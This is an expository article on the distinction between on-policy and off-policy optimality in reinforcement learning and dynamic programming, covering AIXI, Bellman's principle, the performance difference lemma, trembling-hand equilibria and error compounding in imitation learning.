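# On-policy and off-policy optimality: whether it matters what an agent would do on histories it never reaches

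## Policies, histories and two meanings of optimal

In the theory of sequential decisions, a policy specifies the agent's next action after every possible history of events. A single run follows only one history, so the agent never uses most of its policy. A policy is on-policy optimal if no other policy does better from the start. This condition restricts the policy only in situations that can arise while the agent follows it. A policy is off-policy optimal if it also chooses well in every other situation, including after actions that the policy would never have taken. Even in a problem with just two decisions, a policy can be on-policy optimal without being off-policy optimal. Specialists use the word "optimal" on its own for both properties.

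The terms are used in general reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of agents that collect reward, with very few assumptions about their environments. The same issue arises in dynamic programming, which solves decision problems backwards from their last step, and in game theory and decision theory, where much can depend on what a player would do at a point that play never reaches.

### Histories and their probabilities

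At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, $h_{<t} = a_1e_1 \ldots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. In the robot example from Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the actions move motors and send data packets, the percepts come from cameras and other sensors, and a human supervisor or a built-in check supplies the reward.

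A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action $a$ after each history $h$. It is deterministic if, after each history, some action has probability 1. An environment $\nu$ gives the probability $\nu(e \mid ha)$ of each percept $e$ after a history $h$ and an action $a$. The true environment is denoted $\mu$.

Much of reinforcement learning assumes that the latest observation contains everything relevant to the next decision, so an agent can return to an earlier state. The general theory drops this assumption and treats the whole history as the state. Hutter (2003) points out in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that every state then occurs at most once in the agent's lifetime, though the agent may face similar situations again.

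Together, a policy and an environment fix the probability of every history:

$$\nu^\pi(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k})\,\nu(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Suppose the policy takes the first action in some history with probability 0.5, and the environment returns the first percept with probability 0.4. The policy then takes the second action with probability 1, and the environment returns the second percept with probability 0.25. The history has probability 0.5 × 0.4 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.05. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, group the policy's factors into $\pi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, e_{<t})$ and the environment's into $\nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$. Each expression is the probability of the sequence before the double bar, given the sequence after it.

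A history is unreached when this product is zero, and the regrouping shows that this can happen in two ways. The history may contain an action to which the policy gives probability zero, or a percept that the environment never produces, such as a seven from an ordinary die. After an action the policy would not have taken, the environment still has definite probabilities for what comes next, so it makes sense to ask which action is best there. After an impossible percept, those probabilities may be undefined. If a theorist specifies an environment by the probabilities of whole percept sequences, the probability of the next percept is a ratio of two of these probabilities, which here is zero divided by zero.

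Randomness in the agent's policy can remove unreached histories of the first sort. Kim and Lee's agent picks an action at random with probability $\tau$, its exploration rate, so each of its $|\mathcal{A}|$ available actions has probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$ after every history. Only the environment can make a history unreachable for such an agent.

Whether a history is "never" reached also depends on whether it is judged by the true environment or by the agent's beliefs. An agent that does not know its environment has to plan with its beliefs, which may rule out things that can happen. For example, an agent that is certain a door is locked gives probability zero to every history in which the door opens. If the door does open, the agent is on a history it had ruled out, and a policy that is on-policy optimal under its beliefs may prescribe any action there. The opposite error,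 giving positive probability to percepts that the environment never produces, is milder because it leads the agent to plan for some events that will not happen.

### Value and action-value

An agent that collects reward for ever may face an infinite sum, so the theory discounts later rewards. In Kim and Lee's version, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, the return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}.$$

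With $\gamma = 0.9$, the next reward counts for 0.1, the one after it for 0.09, the third for 0.081, and the weights add up to 1. The value $V^\pi_\nu(h)$ is the expected return from history $h$ onward when policy $\pi$ acts in environment $\nu$. The action-value $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Each determines the other through the Bellman equations:

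$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a),$$

$$Q^\pi_\nu(h,a) = \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)\,\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma V^\pi_\nu(hae)\big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value any policy achieves from $h$, and $Q^*_\nu(h,a)$ is the action-value of $a$ with the best possible continuation.

Off-policy optimality only makes sense if a policy has a value even after histories that the policy itself rules out. This value looks like a conditional expectation, but one cannot condition in the ordinary way on an event of probability zero. If a policy is inconsistent with the history, Hutter therefore replaces it with a modified policy whose earlier outputs match the history and whose present and later outputs stay the same. Every policy then has a value after every history, whatever caused the actions in it.

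### A tree with two decisions

An agent can go right or left. Going right gives a reward of 1 and ends the problem. Going left leads to a second choice, where going up gives 0.6 and going down gives 0. Nothing is random, and each reward is the total for its path, so discounting doesn't matter. There are four deterministic policies.

| First choice | Choice after left | Value from the start | Value after left | On-policy optimal | Off-policy optimal |
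|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | up | 1 | 0.6 | yes | yes |
| right | down | 1 | 0 | yes | no |
| left | up | 0.6 | 0.6 | no | no |
| left | down | 0 | 0 | no | no |

The policy in the second row goes right and would choose down on the left. It has value 1, the highest possible. Its bad choice does not lower this value, because an agent with this policy never gets to make it. Yet a person who found the agent on the left, about to choose 0 over 0.6, would hardly call it optimal. A policy that goes right and would choose at random on the left also has value 1, whatever the odds.

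In symbols, with $\epsilon$ for the empty history at the start, a policy is on-policy optimal in $\nu$ if

$$V^\pi_\nu(\epsilon) = V^*_\nu(\epsilon),$$

and off-policy optimal in $\nu$ if

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = V^*_\nu(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

Off-policy optimality implies on-policy optimality, because the empty history is one of the histories. The converse fails, as the second row of the table shows. On-policy optimality does guarantee optimal behaviour on every history the agent reaches, since a mistake there would lower the policy's value from the start.

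Published definitions differ on which of the two conditions they impose. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, call a policy optimal only if it attains the optimal value after all histories, which is the off-policy condition. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define the optimal policy as the one with the highest value from the start, which is the on-policy condition. Hutter's 2003 article contains both. It first defines the best agent by its total expected reward, and the inequality it then derives for later steps compares that agent only with policies consistent with the history so far. It later ranks policies by intelligence, where one policy is at least as intelligent as another only if its expected reward is at least as high after every history. The policies in the first two rows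 of the table tie under Hutter's first definition, but under the same kind of ranking, applied to the tree, the policy in the first row ranks strictly higher.

Choosing the stronger condition sacrifices no value. Leike and Hutter note that with finitely many actions and percepts, bounded rewards and discount weights with a finite sum, every environment has a policy that is optimal in their sense, and that policy also has the highest value from the start. The doubt about off-policy optimality is therefore whether the additional requirement means anything, since the agent's reward does not depend on it. This applies to the environments defined above, which react to the agent's actions and have no access to the rest of its policy.

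### AIXI

The agent in which the two meanings have caused most trouble is AIXI, Hutter's theoretical model of an ideal learner that starts with almost no knowledge of its surroundings. AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each program $q$ the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is the program's length in bits. One additional bit halves the weight, so simple worlds start with more credit than complicated ones. The weighted average of all these environments is the mixture environment,

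$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}),$$

in which $w_\nu$ is the weight of environment $\nu$. As percepts arrive, environments that predicted them badly lose influence. For any finite sequence of percepts there is some program that would produce it, so the mixture rules out no percept. By AIXI's own beliefs, then, only an action can put a history out of reach.

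The other half of the definition is planning. AIXI looks ahead to a horizon $m$ and picks

$$a_t^* = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\max_{a_{t+1}}\sum_{e_{t+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{t:m} \mid h_{<t} \,\|\, a_{t:m}).$$

The calculation runs from the inside out. For each possible history up to the last step, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It then averages over the percepts that could have led there, finds the best action one step earlier, and repeats this back to the present. In the two-decision tree, it first finds that left is worth 0.6, the larger of 0.6 and 0, and then compares 0.6 with 1. It therefore works out a good choice for the left branch before rejecting that branch. No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI serves as a theoretical standard rather than a design.

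The planning formula accepts any history as input, including one that contains actions AIXI would not have taken. Definitions of AIXI differ on whether it must follow the formula after such a history. Wyeth and Hutter define the optimal policy by its value from the start. They then present the formula as a constraint on the action AIXI chooses after each history, but add a footnote: "Technically this constraint may be ignored off-policy." Their definition therefore allows a whole family of policies. These all follow the formula on the histories they reach, where they can differ only in how they break ties between equally good actions, and they may do anything on other histories. Leike and Hutter's definition requires a policy to follow the formula after every history. Kim and Lee also require this, defining AIXI as the policy that picks the action with the highest $Q^*_\xi$ whatever the history.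 An observer could not tell the two versions apart in an undisturbed run, but they can act differently once something alters the agent's actions.

### Off-policy learning is a different idea

In reinforcement learning, "on-policy" and "off-policy" also refer to a distinction about data. A method learns off-policy if it learns about one policy from experience that another policy produced, for example when it works out how best to drive from recordings of mediocre drivers. Off-policy optimality is a property of a finished policy in a given environment, regardless of how the policy was learned. Even the policy of an agent that knew the environment perfectly from the beginning can lack it. The agent in the tree may know all three payoffs and still have a policy that would choose down.

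Leike and Hutter's version of AIXI is off-policy optimal with respect to its beliefs, the mixture $\xi$. But they report that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions in the true environment, and generally not the value of actions it does not take. After an unfamiliar history, its choices are the best ones according to its beliefs, but those beliefs may be inaccurate because nothing it has experienced bears on what happens there. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* nonetheless describes off-policy learning as highly desirable, because an agent should be confident that its current policy is the best one, which requires correctly predicting that the alternatives are worse.

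One property combines these ideas. Researchers call it self-optimizing, and Kim and Lee describe it as "off-policy asymptotic optimality". A policy $\bar\pi$ is self-optimizing if, in every environment $\nu$ of a given class, the gap $V^*_\nu(h) - V^{\bar\pi}_\nu(h)$ shrinks to zero as the history $h$ grows, where $h$ is produced by an earlier policy $\pi'$ that the learner doesn't control. The learner must eventually act well after these histories, some of which it might never have reached itself. Kim and Lee cite a 2002 result of Hutter's that AIXI has this property whenever any policy does.

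Their own agent, AIQI, does not always have this property. AIQI has no model of the environment and predicts each action's return directly from past returns. When those returns come from another player, it learns how well an action turns out if that player continues. In the tree, AIQI would learn from a player who always chose down that left yields 0, which is true for that player but false for a better one. Kim and Lee prove that there are classes of environments in which some policy is self-optimizing but AIQI is not, even approximately. They also prove that when AIQI generates its own experience, its value eventually stays within any chosen margin of the optimum, given suitable settings and a class of predictors that includes the true one.

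### Four questions

A policy that goes right, but would choose down if it were on the left, may or may not be defective, depending on circumstances that the tree omits.

If a mechanical fault or another person can send the agent left regardless of what it chose, the agent may have to make the second choice, and the difference between 0.6 and 0 becomes a real loss.

What an agent would do on histories it never reaches can matter if the agent relies on predictions of its own later behaviour. AIXI values going left at 0.6 because it assumes the best continuation, whereas an agent that expects itself to choose down after going left values it at 0. Both values are below the reward of 1 for going right, so both agents go right. If going right gave a reward of only 0.3, the second agent would still go right and would miss the better option.

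An agent that always goes right receives no evidence about the left branch, so experience cannot correct its beliefs about the actions there. If up really gave a reward of 5, the agent could not learn this from its rewards on the right.

What an agent would do on histories it never reaches can matter when others respond to it. Suppose a rival forecasts what the agent would choose on the left, and uses that forecast to decide whether going right gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent's policy on the left then helps determine its reward for going right, even if it never goes left.

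## The case that only reached histories count

On one view, nothing is wrong with an agent that goes right in the two-decision tree but would choose down on the left, because it will never reach the left. A mathematical argument supports this view for every environment of the kind defined so far.

### Policies that agree where it counts

Suppose two policies, $\pi$ and $\rho$, give the same action probabilities after every history that $\pi$ reaches in an environment $\nu$. They then produce every history with the same probability. The proof goes forward one step at a time. Both policies start from the empty history. If both have produced a history $h$ with the same positive probability, they choose the next action with the same probabilities, because they agree on $h$. The environment then responds to each action with the same probabilities, because $\nu(e \mid ha)$ depends only on the history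 and the action. So every one-step extension of $h$ is equally probable under both policies:

$$\nu^\pi(hae) = \nu^\pi(h)\,\pi(a \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha) = \nu^\rho(h)\,\rho(a \mid h)\,\nu(e \mid ha) = \nu^\rho(hae).$$

If $h$ has probability zero under both policies, so do all its extensions. The two policies therefore reach exactly the same histories.

Both policies give the same distribution for total reward, the time until the first accident and anything else one could compute from the record of a run. They would therefore still tie if reward were replaced with another measure of the outcome, or if each agent were run a million times from the start.

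The argument also works for an agent that is unsure which environment it is in. If a history has positive probability in some environment $\nu$ with weight $w_\nu$, it has positive probability in the mixture, since $\xi^\pi(h) \geq w_\nu\,\nu^\pi(h)$. A policy that agrees with $\pi$ on every history $\pi$ reaches in the mixture therefore has the same value as $\pi$ in every environment the agent considers possible. Hutter proved in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that a policy with the highest value in the mixture is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. His proof compares values from the start, so changing such a policy on histories it cannot reach in any environment leaves it Pareto-optimal.

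### Where a policy loses value

When a policy is not optimal, we can work out exactly where it loses value. The loss from taking action $a$ after history $h$ is $V^*_\nu(h) - Q^*_\nu(h,a)$, the value the agent gives up by taking $a$ now, assuming the best possible continuation. The loss is never negative, because $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the largest action-value at $h$.

The gap between the optimal value and the policy's own value at $h$ then splits into two parts:

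$$V^*_\nu(h) - V^\pi_\nu(h) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\big[V^*_\nu(h) - Q^*_\nu(h,a)\big] + \sum_a \pi(a \mid h)\big[Q^*_\nu(h,a) - Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)\big].$$

The first sum is the expected loss from the immediate action. In the second sum, the two action-values include the same expected next reward, which cancels. What remains is the gap at the next history, discounted once:

$$Q^*_\nu(h,a) - Q^\pi_\nu(h,a) = \gamma\sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)\big[V^*_\nu(hae) - V^\pi_\nu(hae)\big].$$

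So the gap now equals the expected loss now plus $\gamma$ times the expected gap one step later. One can split the later gap in the same way, and after $n$ rounds the part still unsplit carries the factor $\gamma^n$. With rewards between 0 and 1 no gap exceeds 1, so this remainder shrinks to zero. Starting from the empty history gives

$$V^*_\nu(\epsilon) - V^\pi_\nu(\epsilon) = \mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}\big(V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - Q^*_\nu(h_{<t},a_t)\big)\right].$$

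The expectation is over the histories that $\pi$ itself produces. Losses on other histories do not appear in it.

The identity is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) proved for any two policies $\tilde\pi$ and $\pi$. The paper defines the advantage of an action as $A_\pi(s,a) = Q_\pi(s,a) - V_\pi(s)$, which is how much better the action is than $\pi$'s usual behaviour in state $s$. The value of $\tilde\pi$ minus the value of $\pi$ is the expected discounted sum of these advantages along the path of $\tilde\pi$. If $\tilde\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\pi$ is an optimal policy, reversing the sign gives the identity above. Exchanging the two policies gives a sum along the optimal policy's path, which becomes useful when an agent predicts its own behaviour. Kakade and Langford worked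 with finitely many states, but their proof still holds if every history counts as a separate state, because no step requires a state to recur. *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) derives the general lemma by the same repeated substitution.

In the original tree, suppose an agent goes left with probability 0.1 and always chooses down once it is there. Its loss from going left is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, and its loss from choosing down is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. Each occurs with probability 0.1, so the agent falls short of the optimum by 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.1. This matches the direct calculation, in which the agent gets a reward of 1 nine times out of ten and otherwise nothing. If the probability of going left falls to 0.001, the shortfall also falls to 0.001. The expected loss from the bad choice on the left is proportional to how often the agent goes left, so it is zero for an agent that never does.

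Since no loss is negative, the expected sum is zero only if every loss along the agent's path is zero with probability 1. A policy is therefore on-policy optimal exactly when it takes actions with the highest $Q^*$ on almost all the histories it reaches. With finitely many actions and percepts, "almost all" means all, because every reached history has positive probability. But if percepts vary continuously, as with a thermometer of unlimited precision, each exact reading might have probability zero, and a policy could respond badly to one particular reading and still be on-policy optimal.

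### When the left branch contains the best outcome

The best outcome may lie on an unreached branch, where a bad choice would seem to reduce the agent's value. For example, if the reward for going left and then up rises from 0.6 to 1.4, the optimal policy takes that path, and the highest value from the start is 1.4. (Dividing all the rewards by 1.4 would keep them between 0 and 1 without changing any comparison.)

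| First choice | Choice after left | Value from the start | Loss at the first choice | Loss at the second choice | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | up | 1 | 0.4 | never made | 0.4 |
| right | down | 1 | 0.4 | never made | 0.4 |
| left | up | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| left | down | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The policy that goes right and would choose down is no longer on-policy optimal. It loses value only at the first choice, where it takes an action worth 1 although one worth 1.4 is available. Changing down to up would gain nothing while the agent still goes right. The policy in the second row loses as much as the one in the first, whose choice on the left is perfect. The bad choice on the left loses 1.4 in the fourth row, where the agent makes it.

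The table also shows why improving a policy can be difficult. Starting from the second row, correcting only the choice on the left leaves the value at 1, and correcting only the first choice reduces it to 0. A learner that changes one choice at a time and judges only by the value from the start would have no reason to make either change. Kakade and Langford describe the same problem in reinforcement learning: the value from the start hardly changes when the policy improves in unlikely states, though the agent may need those improvements to do well. In one of their two-state examples, the agent learned to stay in the first state. It came to spend as little as one step in ten million in the second, so it learned almost nothing there and its progress nearly stopped. Their remedy is to train the agent from a wider spread of starting states. This is a good reason to attend to unlikely histories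 while searching for a policy, but it does not show that a bad instruction makes a finished policy worse if the agent never uses it.

### Bellman's principle and its exception

Dynamic programming rests on a principle that appears to rule out bad choices on unreached histories. In *The Theory of Dynamic Programming*, Bellman (1954) wrote that under this "principle of optimality", an optimal policy is such that "whatever the initial state and initial decisions are", the remaining decisions are optimal for the state that results. If "initial decisions" means any decisions, the principle is false for policies that are optimal only when judged from the start. In the original tree, the policy that goes right but would choose down after going left is a counterexample, because down is a bad choice there.

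Bellman used the word "policy" in two ways, and only the second allows this exception. He first defined a policy as a sequence of decisions. In a process without chance, such a sequence contains no instructions for states off its path, so the remaining decisions always apply to the state that the earlier ones produced. But he also recommended specifying a policy as a general rule that gives a decision for each current state, including states that the process never visits.

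One of his examples involves two gold mines, Anaconda and Bonanza, and a delicate machine. Each use of the machine in a mine either extracts a fixed fraction of the gold there or, with some probability, breaks the machine for good. The aim is to extract as much gold as possible, on average, before the machine breaks. If the fraction is one half and the probability of breaking is the same in both mines, the best rule is to use the machine wherever more gold remains. If Anaconda starts with 80 units and Bonanza with 50, the amounts go from (80, 50) to (40, 50), then (40, 25), then (20, 25), for as long as the machine works. The rule also selects Anaconda at (80, 25), but the owner could get there only by violating the rule and using the machine in Bonanza first. Changing the rule to select Bonanza at (80, 25) would therefore not change the expected amount of gold.

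Bellman offered the principle as an intuition. For reached histories a short proof is available. Suppose a policy $\pi$ is optimal from the start but falls short of the optimum after some history $h$ at step $t$. Replace its behaviour from $h$ onward with the best continuation. The value from the start rises by

$$\gamma^{t-1}\,\nu^\pi(h)\,\big[V^*_\nu(h) - V^\pi_\nu(h)\big].$$

If $\pi$ reaches $h$, the increase is positive, which contradicts the assumption that $\pi$ was optimal. If $\pi$ does not reach $h$, the increase is zero and there is no contradiction. Bellman's principle therefore holds for policies that are optimal from the start, except on histories of probability zero.

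Bellman's method still works despite the exception. His equations give the highest value attainable from each state as a maximum over the decisions available there, so this value doesn't depend on what a particular policy would do. Solving the equations for every state yields a good decision for every state, including many that the resulting policy never visits.

### Optimal for one start, or at every later point

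Later work in dynamic programming treated the two standards as separate properties. Sudderth's *Some Finitely Additive Dynamic Programming* sets out a discounted model in which a player moves among states and collects a bounded reward at each step. In this model, "plan" means the same as "policy".

David Blackwell studied this model in *Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1965), allowing infinitely many states and actions. He proved that, for any probability distribution over starting states and any positive margin, some plan comes within that margin of the best attainable value from every starting state outside a set of probability zero. He also showed that such exceptions are sometimes unavoidable. In his counterexample, the reward is 1 if the state and action together belong to a certain set, and 0 otherwise. Blackwell admitted only plans that satisfy Borel measurability, a technical condition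 which ensures that their expected rewards are well defined. Every such plan misses an available reward of 1 from some starting state.

Lester Dubins and William Sudderth studied the stricter standard in *Persistently ε-Optimal Strategies* (1977). Secchi and Sudderth (1997) extend the definition from gambling theory to games in *Persistently Good Strategies for Nonleavable Stochastic Games With Finite State Space*. A strategy is persistently optimal within a margin $\delta$ if it is within $\delta$ of the best from the start and, after every partial history, the rest of the strategy is within $\delta$ of the best from the current state. This includes histories that the strategy itself would avoid. A strategy that depends only on the current state and is within $\delta$ of the best from every starting state meets this standard automatically, since each later state could equally have been the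 start.

In other problems the stricter standard is unattainable. Secchi and Sudderth give a one-player example, which Jan van der Wal adapted from Blackwell. The player holds a prize worth $2^x$, where $x$ is a positive whole number. She can cash it and finish, or gamble. If she wins the gamble, $x$ rises by 1 and the prize doubles; if she loses, she gets nothing. Her chance of winning is

$$\frac{1 + 1/x}{2\,(1 + 1/(x+1))},$$

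which is slightly more than one half, so one more gamble before cashing always raises her expected payoff. If she plans to gamble $n$ times and then cash, the plan is worth

$$2^x\,\frac{1 + 1/x}{1 + 1/(x+n)}.$$

This rises towards $2^x(1 + 1/x)$ as $n$ grows, but never reaches it.

If $x = 5$, the prize is worth 32 and the limit is 38.4. A plan to gamble 33 times and then cash is worth about 37.4, which is within 1 of the limit. But if the player wins all 33 gambles, she holds a prize of about 275 billion, and cashing it gives up about 7 billion in expected value. Her chance of getting this far is only about 1.4 in 10 billion, so this loss lowers the plan's expected value at the start by slightly less than 1.

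If she wants to be within 1 of the best at every stage, she may cash at $x$ with probability at most $x/2^x$, because cashing there gives up $2^x/x$. Secchi and Sudderth show that a player who respects this limit at every stage collects at most $3x + 6$ on average. From $x = 5$ that is 21, far below 38.4, so no strategy is persistently within 1 of the best. These histories are improbable rather than unreached, but they raise the same issue of whether to weigh a loss by how likely it is. A player who weighs losses this way can have a strategy worth 37.4.

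The example also shows where the loss identity fails. A player who gambles for ever never takes an action that lowers the best attainable value, so her loss is zero at every step, but she never cashes the prize and ends with nothing. The identity fails because prizes have no upper bound and there is no discounting, so the remainder in the proof does not shrink to zero. A complete test of optimality for such problems must also check that the player eventually collects the value she has preserved. Dubins and Leonard Savage characterised optimal strategies for gambling problems, and Sudderth (1972), in *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies*, added conditions for strategies that are optimal only within a margin.

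Secchi and Sudderth prove that an agent can meet the stricter standard even against an opponent, in a class of two-player games with bounded payoffs and finitely many states where one side's gain is the other's loss. Their strategy proceeds in phases and halves the permitted error in each new phase, so the total error still to come is always small, whatever has happened before.

### What the argument assumes

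Even with bounded, discounted rewards, the case for ignoring unreached histories depends on three conditions.

The proof that two policies produce the same outcomes used the same probabilities $\nu(e \mid ha)$ for both, so the environment must be fixed and respond only to actions. A rival who predicts the agent's choice on the left and acts on that prediction violates this condition.

The agent's actions must also occur as chosen, with no fault that sends it left after it has chosen to go right. A defender of the view can allow for such faults by counting any history that a fault makes possible as a reached history. The view then requires good choices on those histories too, including ones the policy would reach only through a fault.

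Finally, the identity measures each choice by its best continuation. In the tree with the reward of 1.4, it therefore attributes the whole loss to the decision to go right. If we instead measure each choice by what the agent would do next, going left is worth 0 and going right is better, so the only mistake is choosing down on the left branch, which the agent never enters. An agent that relies on predictions of its own later behaviour evaluates its first decision in this second way.

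## The case for acting well after every history

The argument that only reached histories count depends on knowing which histories those are. The policy and the environment together determine them, but nobody observes the environment directly. An engineer who claims that an agent never goes left is predicting this from a model of the agent's motors, its surroundings and the people nearby. If the prediction is wrong, a guarantee limited to the predicted histories does not cover what the agent does after going left.

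An agent with an off-policy optimal policy doesn't need this prediction. In the original tree it would choose up on the left, whether it got there through a worn gear, a shove or a mistake in the engineer's model. Game theorists apply a similar standard to players. Backward induction solves a game by working back from its last move, and *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) describes it as the idea that rational players pursue their future goals "no matter what happened in the past". A player who has made one mistake still has something to lose, so they still have reason to avoid another.

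This protection is limited because a policy is optimal only for a particular environment. The agent still acts well if the engineer is wrong about where it will go, but it may choose badly on the left if she is also wrong about the rewards for up and down, however carefully she planned for that branch.

### A small chance of error in every action

Game theorists found the same gap in their definition of equilibrium. The definition requires each player's strategy to be a best reply to the others' strategies, but this can leave play unrestricted in parts of the game that nobody reaches. Reinhard Selten first tried to close the gap by requiring equilibrium in every subgame, which is mainly used to exclude empty threats against other players. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten (1975) judged that this did not remove every difficulty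 with unreached parts of the game. Under his stricter standard, a player's hand may tremble, so each available action has some small probability of occurring by mistake. Strategies meet this standard if they are the limit of equilibria of these error-prone games as the probability of error shrinks to zero.

The idea also works for a single agent. Suppose that at each choice in the original tree, the agent has a 0.01 probability of taking the action it did not choose.

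| First choice | Choice after left | Value without errors | Value with 1 per cent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | up | 1 | 0.99594 |
| right | down | 1 | 0.99006 |
| left | up | 0.6 | 0.59806 |
| left | down | 0 | 0.01594 |

An agent with the first policy gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.99. Otherwise it lands on the left, where it goes up 99 times in 100, so its expected reward there is 0.594. Its total expected reward is 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.594 = 0.99594. With the second policy, the expected reward on the left is 0.006, because the agent goes up only by mistake.

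The first two policies no longer tie. The gap between them is 0.00588, and for a general error rate $\eta$ it is $0.6\,\eta(1-2\eta)$. The gap shrinks to zero as $\eta$ does, but up is still better at every positive error rate below one half. Selten's method takes the limit of these best policies and therefore selects up, even though up and down tie when the error rate is exactly zero.

The same holds in larger problems. When every action has positive probability, only the environment can make a history unreachable, so a policy with the highest value from the start must act optimally after every history that can occur in the environment. On-policy optimality then implies off-policy optimality, except on histories with percepts that the environment never produces.

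"Optimally" here takes account of future errors, and game theorists disagree about whether it should. *Perfect Quasi-Perfect Equilibrium* (Blume and Meier, 2019) discusses a one-player tree in which the player can take a payoff of 1 immediately, or pass and then choose between 1 and 0. Off-policy optimality permits passing, because the best continuation also yields 1. Quasi-perfect equilibrium (van Damme, 1984), in which a player allows for other people's errors but not her own future ones, also permits passing. For a single agent in a fixed environment, the two standards coincide, because both require an action with the highest $Q^*$ after every history.

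Blume and Meier find it odd to pass, because if mistakes are possible at all, passing risks one when the best payoff is available immediately. With an error rate of 1 per cent, passing is worth 0.99. Under the standard they propose, players allow for their own future errors but treat them as infinitely less likely than other players' errors. In this tree, that standard permits only taking the 1 at once. An agent whose errors are frequent enough to matter should give up some reward to avoid situations where a mistake could lose it more. At 1 per cent, a second choice between $x$ and 0 is worth more than a certain reward of 1 only if $x$ exceeds about 1.01.

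*Uncertainty aversion and equilibrium in extensive games* accepts that trembles are a logically consistent explanation of departures from rational play, but questions whether they are empirically plausible. The doubt matters for a single agent too, because the best response to a departure can depend on what caused it. A tremble at one choice doesn't make a tremble at the next more likely, but real faults often persist. Suppose a reversed wire sends the agent left when it chooses right, and would also send it down when it chooses up. If up is the better move on the left, an agent that knew about the wire should choose down there, since the wire would then send it up.

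### How small risks add up

Even when an engineer can't say which fault will occur, she may be able to limit the damage. Suppose that at each step, a run still on the expected histories has a chance of at most $\delta$ of leaving them. The chance that it stays on them for $T$ steps is then at least $(1-\delta)^T$, which is never less than $1 - T\delta$. So the chance of leaving is at most $T\delta$. If leaving costs at most $L$, whenever it happens, then

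$$\text{expected loss from leaving} \leq T\delta L.$$

The table shows the chance of leaving at least once when $\delta$ is exactly one in a million at every step.

| Steps | Chance of leaving at least once | $T\delta$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 100% |
| 10,000,000 | more than 99.99% | 1,000% |

An agent that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. Over that period it will more likely than not do something that an observer of any single step would have considered almost impossible. (The bound $T\delta$ overstates the chance in long runs, and once it exceeds 100 per cent it gives no information.)

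The figure of 63 per cent depends on the risk staying the same throughout the run. Suppose instead that one robot in a million has a defect that makes it leave at the first step, and the others never leave. A robot picked at random then has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving, whether it runs for one step or a million. An engineer who knows only the average failure rate in short tests cannot tell which case she is in.

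The designer can reduce the expected loss by making departures rarer or less harmful. Showing that they are rare takes a lot of testing. Even if each step is an independent trial, she needs about three million steps without a departure to rule out a rate of one in a million with 95 per cent confidence. To keep the chance of a departure below 1 per cent over a million steps, the rate must be below about one in a hundred million, and showing that with the same confidence takes about 300 million steps without a departure. The tests must also resemble the conditions in which the agent will work.

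Better behaviour after a departure lowers $L$ whatever the value of $\delta$. If the agent accidentally moves left in the tree, choosing up instead of down reduces the resulting loss from 1 to 0.4.

### Learning from an expert who makes no mistakes

Researchers in imitation learning have studied departures from an expert's behaviour that do more harm the longer the task lasts. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, a program learns from demonstrations to predict what the expert would do in each situation. A competent driver stays near the middle of the road, so recordings of her driving contain little about how to recover from the edge. A program that drifts to the edge has to act in a situation its training hardly covered.

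Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of policy $\pi$. If the learner disagrees with the expert $\pi^E$ at a rate $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert encounters, then

$$J(\pi) \leq J(\pi^E) + T^2\epsilon.$$

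This is $T\delta L$ with $\delta = \epsilon$ and $L = T$, because after one mistake the learner may incur a loss of 1 at every remaining step. With 100 steps and one error per thousand steps, the learner makes 0.1 errors on average if someone puts it back on the expert's path after each error. If nobody does, its extra loss is at most 10, a tenth of the highest possible total.

Growth of this kind does occur. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) reports an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In his formula for the expected number of mistakes, one error makes every later prediction wrong until a second error cancels it. With the same 100 steps and one error per thousand, the formula gives about 4.7 mistakes.

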